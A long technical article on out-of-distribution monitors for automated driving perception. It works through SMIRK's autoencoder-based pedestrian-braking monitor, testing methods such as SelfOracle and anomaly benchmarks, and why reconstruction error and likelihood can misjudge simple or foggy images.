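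2. YOLOv5, an object detector, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it reports one, the monitor scores that part of the image with an autoencoder and rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is above a threshold.
4. A rule engine checks whether the detection is physically plausible. For example, pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

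At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 m in 4 seconds, which roughly matches the 80 m range in most of the performance requirements.

The monitor can therefore prevent braking but never start it. The engineers chose this arrangement after a hazard analysis. They rated missing a pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking", or braking for something that is not a pedestrian, as slightly less severe, but the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) had already identified ghost braking as the main hazard in an early version of the design, because another vehicle might hit the car from behind.

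This reasoning assumes an attentive driver, although emergency braking is most useful when the driver is not paying attention. The ODD also excludes other traffic, so a rear-end collision cannot happen in the conditions the safety case covers. Ranking the two hazards this way makes more sense for a public road than for the simulated one.

The 2021 plan was to ask the driver to take over whenever the monitor rejected an image. In the finished system, the car does not brake in that case, and the driver remains in control.

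### Choosing the part of the image to score

At first the engineers gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the reconstruction error hardly differed between images of a pedestrian and images of a simple geometric shape, because the background accounted for most of the average error.

They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. One took a square centred on the detection, and another padded the whole bounding box to a square with grey pixels. The third, which SMIRK uses, worked best. It stretched the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data.

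Stretching removes most of the background and gives every crop a similar layout, but it distorts the picture. A running person has a wider box than a standing one, so stretching squeezes the figure sideways. A person half outside the camera's view is stretched to the proportions of a whole body. This distortion seems to matter, because in one of the two test sets the monitor caused 21 new misses, all of running pedestrians, and in 16 of these the person touched the edge of the picture.

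Cropping also prevents the system from using the whole scene to detect fog and darkness. The engineers expect future systems to combine several selections from the same image.

### The code and the threshold

The autoencoder comes from Alibi Detect, an open-source library. Its encoder has three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer that produces a code of 1,024 numbers. The engineers limited the code to this size to save memory on the graphics processor. They report 96.66% compression, which implies an input of about 30,700 values, 30 times the size of the code. Cai and Koutsoukos also used 1,024 latent variables, but for an input almost five times as large, so SMIRK's autoencoder compresses its input much less than theirs.

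The monitor rejects a detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical pixel error of about 6% of the brightness range. The engineers chose the threshold using validation images that included a known type of outlier, a cylinder crossing the road. At 0.004, the number of rejected images roughly equals the number of outliers in the validation set.

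If 60 images are outliers and the monitor rejects 60 images, then it must reject one pedestrian for every outlier it accepts. The rule therefore makes the two kinds of error equal in number but not in rate. The validation set had 27,843 images, of which only about 64 would have shown a cylinder if cylinders were as common there as in the development data overall. With five errors of each kind, the monitor would accept 8% of the cylinders but reject only 0.02% of the pedestrians.

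The engineers also simulated only 20 cylinder crossings and put about a fifth of the development data into the validation set, so the threshold probably depends on around four crossings by a single grey object. Unlike a conformal threshold, this threshold does not limit how often the monitor rejects ordinary pedestrians.

### Close objects and repeated images

The autoencoder could not reliably separate cylinders from people at close range in the validation images. The engineers compared the errors for all distances and for objects more than 10, 20 and 30 m away. Separation was very good beyond 30 m, but a 30 m limit would have kept the monitor off for much of the approach, so they settled on 10 m. They attribute the poor results at close range to the training data, in which most pedestrians were farther away.

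Within 10 m, SMIRK accepts a pedestrian detection regardless of the autoencoder's result. This exception matters less at normal driving speeds, because the radar triggers the check when a collision is 4 seconds away. That point is 10 m from the object only if the gap is closing at 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. At higher speeds the check starts much farther away, unless someone enters the car's path late.

SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, whatever later images show. The engineers could adopt this rule because each scenario contains only one object. On a street with several people, the system would have to track each person to apply the rule to the right one.

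The first image in which YOLOv5 reports a pedestrian usually determines whether the car brakes. The car brakes at once if the monitor accepts that image, but if the monitor rejects it, the car will not brake for that person, even if every later image looks normal. Smoothing or cumulative sums would prevent a single unusual image from deciding the result.

### Results on the two test sets

The engineers simulated eight human figures, each in the same 616 scenarios, and five geometric shapes, each in 20 scenarios. They divided the images by figure, so that no person or shape appeared in more than one data set:

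- **Development:** a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, a man in business clothes, and the cylinder.
- **Internal test:** a woman in casual clothes, a man in business-casual clothes, the sphere and the cone.
- **Verification:** a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

Engineers from a different company, who had not helped to develop the networks, carried out the verification.

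A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered. A false positive could therefore be a box around a cone or a badly placed box around a real person. The numbers in the table are counts of images.

| | Internal test: YOLOv5 alone | Internal test: with monitor | Verification: YOLOv5 alone | Verification: with monitor |
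|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 173 | 193 | 165 | 2,927 |

(One of the article's tables prints 2,972 for the last figure as well, but the number of correct detections within 50 m fell by exactly 2,762, which gives 2,927.)

The monitor rejected every geometric shape that YOLOv5 had misclassified as a person. The remaining false positives within 80 m were poorly placed boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would have been correct.

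In the internal test, the monitor removed 431 false positives and 20 correct detections. In verification, it removed 307 false positives but also 2,762 correct detections, about nine for every false positive. About 97% of the images contained a pedestrian, so these totals do not measure how often either error would occur on a road.

### Checking the requirements

The engineers concluded that the system with the monitor met all its requirements. These are the verification results for the four requirements that concern detection errors:

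| Requirement | Limit used in the test | YOLOv5 alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages of correct detections look lower than they should because the engineers divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The system with the monitor detected the pedestrian in about 98% of the images that contained one.

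The last requirement, as written, is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, not 3%. The system with the monitor fails on 2.3%, so it does not meet this requirement. YOLOv5 alone meets it easily but produces too many false positives, so neither version satisfies all four requirements as written.

### Which pedestrians the monitor rejected

The article gives separate results for men, women and children. Each test set contained at most one figure from each group, so these results can be matched to individual figures. The table covers all distances.

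| Figure | Test set | Missed by YOLOv5 alone | Missed with monitor | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, casual clothes | Internal | 91 | 102 | 11 |
| Man, business-casual clothes | Internal | 99 | 109 | 10 |
| Woman, business clothes | Verification | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | Verification | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Male construction worker | Verification | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the new misses in verification. Without the monitor, YOLOv5 missed this figure least often. This clearly illustrates the problem Guérin and colleagues raised, in which a monitor rejects unfamiliar images that the component handles correctly.

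His absence from the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because none of the five figures in the table was in the training data and the monitor accepted nearly all images of the other four. The monitor does not reject men in general either, since it accepted almost every image of the man in business-casual clothes.

The most likely cause is the worker's outfit. The training figures wore casual, business-casual or business clothes. The woman in business clothes and the two adults in the internal test wore similar clothes, and the child wore jeans and a sweatshirt. The worker's clothes probably differed more in colour and pattern, so the autoencoder would have had trouble reproducing them. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Retraining the autoencoder with the worker included, or showing it the same man in ordinary clothes, would test it directly.

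All the new misses in verification were within 50 m. A distant person covers only a few pixels, and stretching them produces a blurred crop with little detail for the autoencoder to reconstruct incorrectly. Closer up, the details of clothing become visible and the reconstruction error can rise above the threshold. When a car approaches a stationary person at more than 45 km/h, the radar triggers the check from over 50 m away, where the monitor caused no new misses. The risk is greater when the car is slower or a person steps into the road late, because the check can then happen within 50 m.

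The average also hides a failed requirement. Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios, so the worker should account for about a third of the images within 50 m, or roughly 31,000. The monitor rejected him in 2,546 of them, or about 8%, which is above the 7% limit on missed pedestrians. The engineers separately examined only children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a rate of 0.81%. They also required the system to identify pedestrians regardless of appearance.

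The ODD lists road workers among the people the car may meet. The complete data set includes a road worker, but the training portion contains only three of the eight figures, and the worker is not one of them. Moving the worker into training might well solve this problem, but it would leave one fewer figure for testing how the monitor responds to someone new.

### Tests of the complete braking system

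The engineers also ran the whole system in the simulator. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. Another 13 scenarios used geometric shapes. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

SMIRK started braking for the pedestrian in all 25 original scenarios and never braked for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely reduced the speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before impact. The repeated scenarios also passed.

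The construction worker appeared in four of the original scenarios, or eight runs counting repetitions, and the car braked every time. This is consistent with the image results. If the monitor had a 9% chance of rejecting him in each run, and the runs were independent, all eight would still succeed about 47% of the time. Testing every pair of values finds gross failures efficiently, but it gives little information about an error that affects one image in eleven.

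### Geometric shapes and real roads

Real causes of ghost braking include animals and traffic cones, but the objects in SMIRK are much simpler. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes them as grey basic shapes, and they all cross the road at a right angle and at the same speed. The radar signal is also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and a basic spherical one for all shapes.

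The simulated scenes contain only what the engineers add, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The engineers regard this lack of variety as a serious limit on their examples of things that are not pedestrians. YOLOv5 learned from three human figures and a cylinder, and the engineers found the cylinder images essential for teaching it to tell people from shapes. A recogniser trained on real streets would have seen thousands of signs, posts and bins. Some of the false positives that the monitor removed may therefore come from the narrow training data.

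The monitor rejected cones and pyramids, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a deer or a life-size picture of a person. The failure with the construction worker is more informative, because lighting, weather and background were all ideal, yet changing the figure was enough to stop the system from recognising many images of a person. Real training data would include far more kinds of clothing, which should reduce such rejections. But an autoencoder that can reproduce a wide variety of clothed people may also reproduce more objects that are not people.

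Production cars can also have trouble with protective clothing, although the cause is different. Spivey (2024) tested emergency braking in three 2023 models from Mazda, Honda and Subaru. An adult-sized dummy crossed the road under different levels of artificial light, dressed in black, white, or black with a reflective jacket or reflective strips. Two of the cars hit the dummy in most of the trials, according to Safety+Health, a safety magazine. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warned in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that the clothes roadway workers wear for safety may make them harder for these systems to recognise. These findings support testing work clothing separately instead of averaging its results with all the others, although the tests don't show that any of these cars used an autoencoder, and SMIRK's daylight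 scenes have no equivalent of reflections at night.

### Extensions and later use

Borg and colleagues planned a series of more capable versions. The next would handle bends, hills, weather and several pedestrians, and they would train it on real as well as simulated images. In a later version, cars would upload data every night, and engineers could find missed pedestrians by looking for cases where the driver braked and SMIRK did not. The same comparison could reveal pedestrians the monitor had wrongly rejected, if the car also recorded the rejections.

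Published extensions have mostly used SMIRK's images rather than its monitor. *Comparing Optical Flow and Deep Learning* (2024) tested fast methods for finding events such as pedestrian crossings in video, using SMIRK's images and real recordings from the Zenseact Open Dataset.

Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, judged the original scenes not representative enough of city junctions because they contain only one pedestrian. So they created MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 simulated sequences with up to three people crossing from each side. Their method converts the movements of detected pedestrians into a barcode-like pattern and looks for the closest match among the 104 sequences. They evaluated it on PIE, a data set with more than 150 real videos of pedestrian crossings, and suggest that it could also be used for out-of-distribution detection in the car. Such a monitor would respond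 to unusual movement patterns and ignore clothing, but would still need the object detector to find the people first.

SMIRK's code remains open and includes commands for training and evaluating the outlier detector, so other researchers can investigate the construction-worker result. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the code, warns against using the system in a real vehicle. RISE also coordinates a successor project that aims to apply safety practices from road vehicles to small transport and delivery robots. Vinnova's *Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* lists the project as running from September 2023 to November 2026.

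## Testing the monitor in simulators and on recorded driving

Every test of a monitor needs a rule for deciding when an alarm is correct. Researchers commonly use one of five, counting an alarm as correct when: the image comes from another data set, the weather has passed a set limit, the scene contains a strange object, the monitored component has made an error, or the vehicle is about to crash. SMIRK's engineers knew what every image contained, so they could count an alarm as correct whenever the detected object was a geometric shape.

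### Images from another data set

The easiest test to set up takes ordinary images from one data set and unfamiliar images from another. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* uses Cityscapes, which contains photographs of mostly German streets, as the ordinary set and the Indian Driving Dataset as the unfamiliar one. When each threshold was set to accept 95% of the ordinary images, most of the monitors built on large pretrained vision models flagged every Indian image.

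Separating the two collections is weak evidence of safety, because they differ in streets, vehicles and cameras, and a monitor might tell them apart by the cameras' colours alone. Stocco and colleagues object to a similar earlier test, in which the training images showed motorways and the unfamiliar ones showed cities, because that difference is far larger than the gradual changes a car meets on the road. Such a test can reveal that a monitor misses even a very large change, but it cannot show whether the monitor would detect fog on a familiar street.

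### Weather beyond a limit

A simulator records the exact weather setting, so engineers know in which frame the rain went beyond the range used in training. The CARLA braking test worked this way. For recorded driving, researchers often add the weather by computer. Foggy Cityscapes, for example, adds artificial fog to the Cityscapes photographs, so the streets and the camera stay the same.

The score then depends heavily on how much weather the researchers add and how they make it. One of the best monitors in the vision-model benchmark missed 36% of the images in light artificial fog and none in dense fog. It also missed none of the images with artificial raindrops on the lens, but 35% of the rainy images in ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Feng and colleagues made their "dark" images by lowering the brightness of ordinary ones. Real night images also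 contain headlights, street lamps and camera noise, so the result may not apply to them.

A weather test has the advantage of isolating one cause. Its weakness is that the monitored component may still work well just beyond the weather limit, or may already have failed before it.

### Strange objects

AnoVox, made with CARLA, contains labelled objects placed where they could endanger road users. *AD4AD* used 1,850 AnoVox frames from ten road scenes, and about 15% of the frames contained such an object. The paper describes AnoVox as more suitable than several older data sets. Lost and Found, for example, has real small obstacles but little variety in its roads. Fishyscapes relies on artificially inserted objects, and RoadAnomaly21 has no ordinary images for measuring false alarms.

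Two of the eight methods tested, RD4AD and Dinomaly, use reconstruction, but they reconstruct the internal features that a pretrained network computes from the image, not its pixels. The table gives F1 for whole images and average precision for the pixels of the object.

| Method | Pretrained network | AUROC, images | F1, images | Average precision, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | MobileNet | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
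| RD4AD | WideResNet | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| RD4AD | DeiT-Small | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| RD4AD | DeiT-Tiny | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Dinomaly | DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Dinomaly | DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

RD4AD with WideResNet almost always gave images with a strange object a higher score than ordinary ones, but marked the object itself poorly. Such an alarm could be useful to a car that only needs to slow down, but not to one that has to steer around the object. The F1 values are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold for each method that gave the highest F1 on the test images. Even Dinomaly tended to miss small or distant objects and produced wrong maps on bends. The benchmark leaves out autoencoders that rebuild pixels, so these scores do not apply to monitors like SMIRK's.

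The moving background in real driving images also makes anomalies hard for an autoencoder to detect, according to *MLE-UVAD* (2026). The paper compares reconstruction methods on recordings from Donkeycar, a self-driving platform.

Some events are strange only because of how people relate to each other. Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026), in *SENSE-VAD*, simulated scenes such as a child running away from an adult, and paired them with ordinary versions in which, for example, the child walks beside the adult. Their data set has 108 clips and about 541,000 frames, including a few real recordings. They tested 11 methods, and the best had an AUROC of 0.57, where chance is 0.5. One method, similar to reconstruction, predicts the next video frame and uses the error as its anomaly score. It reached 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

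Nguyen and colleagues explain that a child running away from an adult moves much like one running towards an adult, so the movement is no harder to predict. But they retrained only two of the 11 methods for the experiment and ran the others with fixed parameters. The 0.45 may therefore partly reflect a predictor that had not been trained for the simulator, and a monitor trained on the car's own roads might do somewhat better.

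Tests with labelled objects or events show whether a monitor reacts to what the researchers chose to label. They are weaker evidence of how it reacts to things the researchers did not think of, and they don't show whether the car would have handled the object safely without an alarm.

### Errors of the monitored component

Testing the monitor against the component's own errors requires knowing the correct answer for every image. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues count an image as dangerous if the object detector misses the runway or reports a box that does not match it. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, and residual hazard is the share of dangerous images it accepts. Availability cost is the share of safe images it rejects.

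The vision-model benchmark includes a test of this kind. Three networks trained on Cityscapes labelled every pixel of the Indian images as road, car, person and so on. The researchers then discarded the images that their monitor scored as least familiar. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The monitor's ranking was therefore related to the network's errors, but the improvement was under six percentage points and required discarding three-quarters of the images, and a car cannot ignore that much of what its camera records.

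Such a test also needs a simple monitor for comparison. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, a monitor that used the planner's internal representation predicted large planning errors with an AUROC of 0.868, but a simpler one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

### SelfOracle and misbehaviour of the vehicle

Steering networks have no single correct output, so the remaining option is to let the car drive and see whether it crashes. The standard example is SelfOracle, the monitor with the Gamma threshold described earlier. Stocco and colleagues ran the full experiment, published in 2020, in a simulator because the available driving recordings contained no crashes or departures from the road.

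They used the Udacity simulator, built for teaching self-driving, with three tracks called Lake, Jungle and Mountain. They drove ten laps of each by hand at up to 30 mph, in both directions, and collected 124,638 images from three cameras on the car. On these images they trained three steering networks:

- DAVE-2, a convolutional network designed by Nvidia
- Epoch, a simpler convolutional network
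- Chauffeur, which combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one and takes 100 previous frames into account.

All three could drive several laps in normal conditions without crashing or leaving the road.

Each network then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, which makes 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 runs. One condition was normal, four each added one of a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and three combined the day-and-night cycle with one type of weather. The light and weather changed gradually and repeated every 60 seconds. Rain, for example, ranged from 100 to 10,000 simulated drops per second. The simulator recorded every collision and departure from the road, then put the car back on the track at the next marker. The researchers collected 765 of these misbehaviours.

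### Sorting the frames into windows

The researchers applied SelfOracle to the recorded images only after the runs, at 10 to 13 frames a second, and had to decide which alarms would have come early enough.

Suppose the car leaves the road at frame 1,000. The 50 frames before that, 950 to 999, form the *reaction period*, the time a driver or backup system would need to react. The 30 frames before the reaction period, 920 to 949, form the *anomalous window*, and an alarm there counts as correct. Earlier frames form *normal windows* of 30 frames each. Frames 1,001 to 1,060 form the *healing period*, when the car gets going again, and are not scored.

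An alarm at frame 930 is therefore correct, and a first alarm at frame 970 is too late. An alarm at frame 900 counts as false, even if the fog that triggered it causes the car to leave the road eight to ten seconds later.

A misbehaviour has an anomalous window only if it comes more than 140 frames (roughly 11 to 14 seconds) after the previous one. This presumably explains why the 765 misbehaviours produced only 526 anomalous windows. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the VAE raised an alarm in 405 of the 526 windows, the 77% given in the article's abstract. A correct alarm comes at least 50 frames before the misbehaviour, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 50 m in that time.

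According to the abstract, SelfOracle can predict misbehaviours up to six seconds in advance. That figure comes from a separate analysis with longer reaction periods, in which performance declined only slightly. Stocco and colleagues warn that the decline may have been small because some unusual weather was present almost continuously on the tracks.

### Ranking and thresholds

The next table shows the results for DAVE-2 in the unusual conditions, with every threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the measured false-alarm rate in normal conditions. The simple autoencoder has one hidden layer and the deep one has five. The LSTM is a recurrent network that predicts the current frame from earlier ones. DeepRoad is the competing method used for comparison.

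| Monitor | AUROC | Misbehaviours caught | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.902 | 149 of 196 (76%) | 304 | 0.329 | 4.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.891 | 138 of 196 (70%) | 260 | 0.347 | 5.0% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.891 | 104 of 196 (53%) | 210 | 0.331 | 4.1% |
| LSTM | 0.903 | 16 of 193 (8%) | 34 | 0.320 | 0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.821 | 6 of 196 (3%) | 22 | 0.214 | 2.4% |
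| DeepRoad | 0.780 | 65 of 196 (33%) | 344 | 0.159 | 5.4% |

The VAE and the LSTM have almost the same AUROC, but the VAE caught nine times as many misbehaviours. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The Gamma fit clearly set the LSTM's threshold too high, because the LSTM gave no false alarms in normal conditions when the target was 5%. A lower threshold would have caught more misbehaviours.

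The convolutional autoencoder's threshold was also too high, since its false-alarm rate was half the target, and it ranked the windows less well than the LSTM did. An engineer choosing by AUROC alone would pick the LSTM, which missed 92% of the misbehaviours at its own threshold.

The first version of Stocco and colleagues' article, published in 2019, has the same results table but reports the 77% together with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. No single threshold gave both figures, because the threshold that caught 77% had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. The 2020 version leaves out the 1%.

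### Precision and rare events

For DAVE-2 with the VAE, the precision is

149 / (149 + 304) = 0.329

so two alarms in three were false. This may seem surprising when the monitor caught 76% of the misbehaviours and raised a false alarm in only 13% of the normal windows. The reason is that the test counts 2,274 normal windows and only 196 anomalous ones, and 13% of the larger number is more than 76% of the smaller.

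The results for Chauffeur show more clearly that the same monitor becomes less precise when the driving network gets better. The VAE did better on this network by both measures, catching 81% of misbehaviours with false alarms in 9.6% of normal windows. But its precision was only 0.20, because Chauffeur misbehaved less often.

On real roads, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a car misbehaves once in 100 hours, or 120,000 three-second windows. At the VAE's rates for DAVE-2, the 5% threshold would give about 5,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.76 correct ones. The 1% threshold gave false alarms in 0.3% of normal windows and caught 55% of misbehaviours, so it would still give 360 false alarms for an average of 0.55 correct ones. Slowing down slightly 360 times in 100 hours might be tolerable, but braking hard that often would not be.

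### How often the alarm was really on

The count of 304 false alarms also leaves out repeated alarms, because Stocco and colleagues assume that the first alarm starts a recovery. It is therefore lower than the number of normal windows with an alarm.

Comparing the published counts gives an estimate of how many windows they left out. With the 1% threshold, the convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms on DAVE-2, so its total of 4,282 covers all the normal windows. The VAE's count includes only 2,274 of them. If the other 2,008 were all repeated false alarms, as the article's description implies, the VAE's alarm was on in 2,312 of the 4,282 normal windows, or 54%.

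Measured this way, the alarm was much less informative. About 6% of the windows with an alarm preceded a misbehaviour, compared with 2.3% of the windows without one. The risk was 2.6 times as high when the alarm was on, which is useful but far from a reliable prediction of a crash. These rates are incompatible with an ordinary AUROC above 0.87, so the published 0.902 must come from the reduced counts or from a different way of scoring each window.

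The totals for all three steering networks show the same pattern. At the 5% threshold, the VAE raised 1,027 separate false alarms in 16,242 normal windows, or about 13.5 hours of driving in unusual conditions. That is 76 an hour, and on the same assumption each lasted 25 seconds on average. Since the weather went through a full cycle every minute, the alarm seems mostly to have started as conditions got worse and stopped as they improved. Under the rule used in the weather tests, many of these alarms would have counted as correct.

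### The comparison with DeepRoad

DeepRoad also compares new images with the training images, but without reconstruction. It uses VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs, to extract features of an image's content and style. It then reduces these features to three numbers and measures their distance from those of the training images. Its designers had not released their code, so Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version. They used 3,000 training images instead of the original 600, and averaged the 500 smallest distances.

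Across all three steering networks, DeepRoad caught 33% of the misbehaviours at the 5% threshold and the VAE caught 77%. However, the VAE's alarm was on much more often, which makes misbehaviours easier to catch. A fairer comparison uses the VAE's 1% threshold, at which its alarm was on in about 31% of normal windows, close to DeepRoad's 28%. The VAE still caught 56% of the misbehaviours, so more frequent alarms don't fully explain its advantage in this experiment. It was also faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per image compared with DeepRoad's 45.

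The result may not apply to DeepRoad in general, because a different implementation, or using more than three numbers per image, might have done better. Later monitors have in turn outperformed SelfOracle.

More recent work also trains monitors directly on misbehaviour. *EvoEye* (2026) labels each frame by whether a collision follows within a set time and trains a monitor to output a collision risk. The monitor then helps choose which new simulations to run, so that it can be trained on situations its earlier data barely covered. Unlike an autoencoder, this monitor needs examples of failure for training.

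### A checklist for published results

SelfOracle's test is more demanding than most, but its results still needed several recalculations to show what a driver would experience. These questions also help with other studies.

- Did the training and test images come from different drives? Dario and colleagues put 22 runways in the training set and five others in the validation set, because images of one runway are nearly alike. SelfOracle's test runs used the same three tracks as its training, so its false-alarm rate says nothing about new roads.
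- Did the researchers set the threshold without unfamiliar images? Feng and colleagues set theirs to catch 95% of the unfamiliar test images, and *AD4AD* uses the threshold with the best F1 on the test set. Both choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but a carmaker cannot make them for dangers it has never seen.
- Did the test include both gradual and sudden changes? Gradual rain tests how soon a monitor reacts to a small shift. A sudden change, such as leaving a tunnel into snow, tests how much time smoothing costs.
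- Are there separate results for each condition? *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data. A monitor with 1% false alarms on average might raise nearly all of them during one snowy hour.
- How long did the alarm take, and how much time was left? The delay runs from the start of the unusual condition to the alarm, and the lead time from the alarm to the crash. A delay of one second may be harmless in slowly thickening fog but too long for emergency braking.
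- How many false alarms were there per hour, and how long did they last? A test also needs enough driving to support a low rate. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms come less than once in 100 hours, a car has to drive about 300 hours without any.
- Does a much simpler monitor do as well? Dario and colleagues use one that checks only an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. If four such numbers detect artificial fog, a good score on that fog is little evidence for an autoencoder.
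- Did the alarm improve the driving? SelfOracle's alarms had no effect on the simulated car, so nobody knows how many of the 405 misbehaviours a response would have prevented, or what the false alarms would have caused. Finding out requires running the same routes with and without the monitor in control, and comparing collisions, unnecessary stops and the distance covered.

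## Why reconstruction error misjudges some scenes, and the proposed repairs

An autoencoder isn't trained to produce a large reconstruction error on unfamiliar images, so it may reconstruct them well. It may also reconstruct ordinary images badly. Even when a high error correctly marks an image as unusual, the monitored component may still handle that image well.

### Why simple images can pass as familiar

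Fog and darkness remove detail, which leaves the autoencoder less to get wrong. A rough model of fog shows how large the effect could be. Fog mixes each pixel value x with a uniform grey g, so the camera records tx + (1 − t)g, where t is the share of the original contrast that survives. Suppose a linear autoencoder can rebuild plain grey exactly. The grey part then adds no error, and the rest shrinks with the contrast:

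e_fog = t² · e_clear

If fog halves the contrast, the reconstruction error falls to a quarter. For an ordinary image with an error of 0.038, the average in the SelfOracle example, the error would drop to about 0.0095. A monitor that responds only to high errors would rate the foggy image as exceptionally familiar. Darkness also lowers the error if the autoencoder can reconstruct a black image.

Deep autoencoders are nonlinear, and one trained only in daylight might rebuild fog badly, which would raise the error. On driving images, SMIRK's engineers found the whole-image error promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, whereas Kaur and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.52 in fog and 0.51 at night. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out, giving values so close to 0.5, but other explanations are possible.

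Much stronger evidence comes from research on generative models, which learn the distribution of a set of images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained VAEs and two other kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. All three kinds gave a higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to their own training photographs. Glow, which calculates likelihoods exactly, averaged 3.46 bits per image value on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

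Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the smaller variation in the house-number images. If two sets of images have the same average image, the difference between their expected log-likelihoods is approximately

½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)]

Here H contains the second derivatives of the model's log-likelihood at the average image, Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the unfamiliar and the training images, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. In a simplified version of Glow, the log-likelihood curves downwards, so a set with less variation gets a higher log-likelihood if the averages are similar. The two sets have similar averages, and the house numbers vary less. Moving the pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. Fog changes the pixel values of a road scene in a similar way, although the experiment did not include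 it.

Likelihood differs from reconstruction error here because these VAEs predict a probability for each of 256 brightness levels instead of a single value. But the reconstructions were misleading too. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) found in *Likelihood Regret* that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed house numbers surprisingly well.

An image can have a very high likelihood without resembling any training image. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If these values were independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, the image with the highest likelihood would be the one in which every value equals its mean. But the squared distance between that image and a random draw would average 150,528, with a standard deviation of about 550, so practically no draw would come near it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution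 Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether likelihoods are typical of the training data rather than whether they are high.

The equivalent for an autoencoder would be to set a lower limit on the error as well as an upper one. The foggy image with an error of 0.0095 would fall below nearly all ordinary errors and raise an alarm, but an empty road under a clear sky might raise one too. In moderate fog, the loss of contrast could lower the error about as much as the unfamiliar appearance raises it, keeping it within its normal range. Xiao and colleagues also point out that the typicality test works on batches of images, not single ones. Consecutive camera frames would make a poor batch because they show nearly the same scene.

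### Three corrected scores

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9. They also took images of random noise and averaged ever larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler.

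Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per value, from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score means the trained model describes the image poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. A simple image no longer gets a low score just for being simple, because L(x) is small too. With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs.

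*Likelihood regret*, the score that Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps the VAE's decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder to suit the one image under test. The score is the resulting improvement in the training objective:

LR(x) = L(θ, φ̂; x) − L(θ, φ; x)

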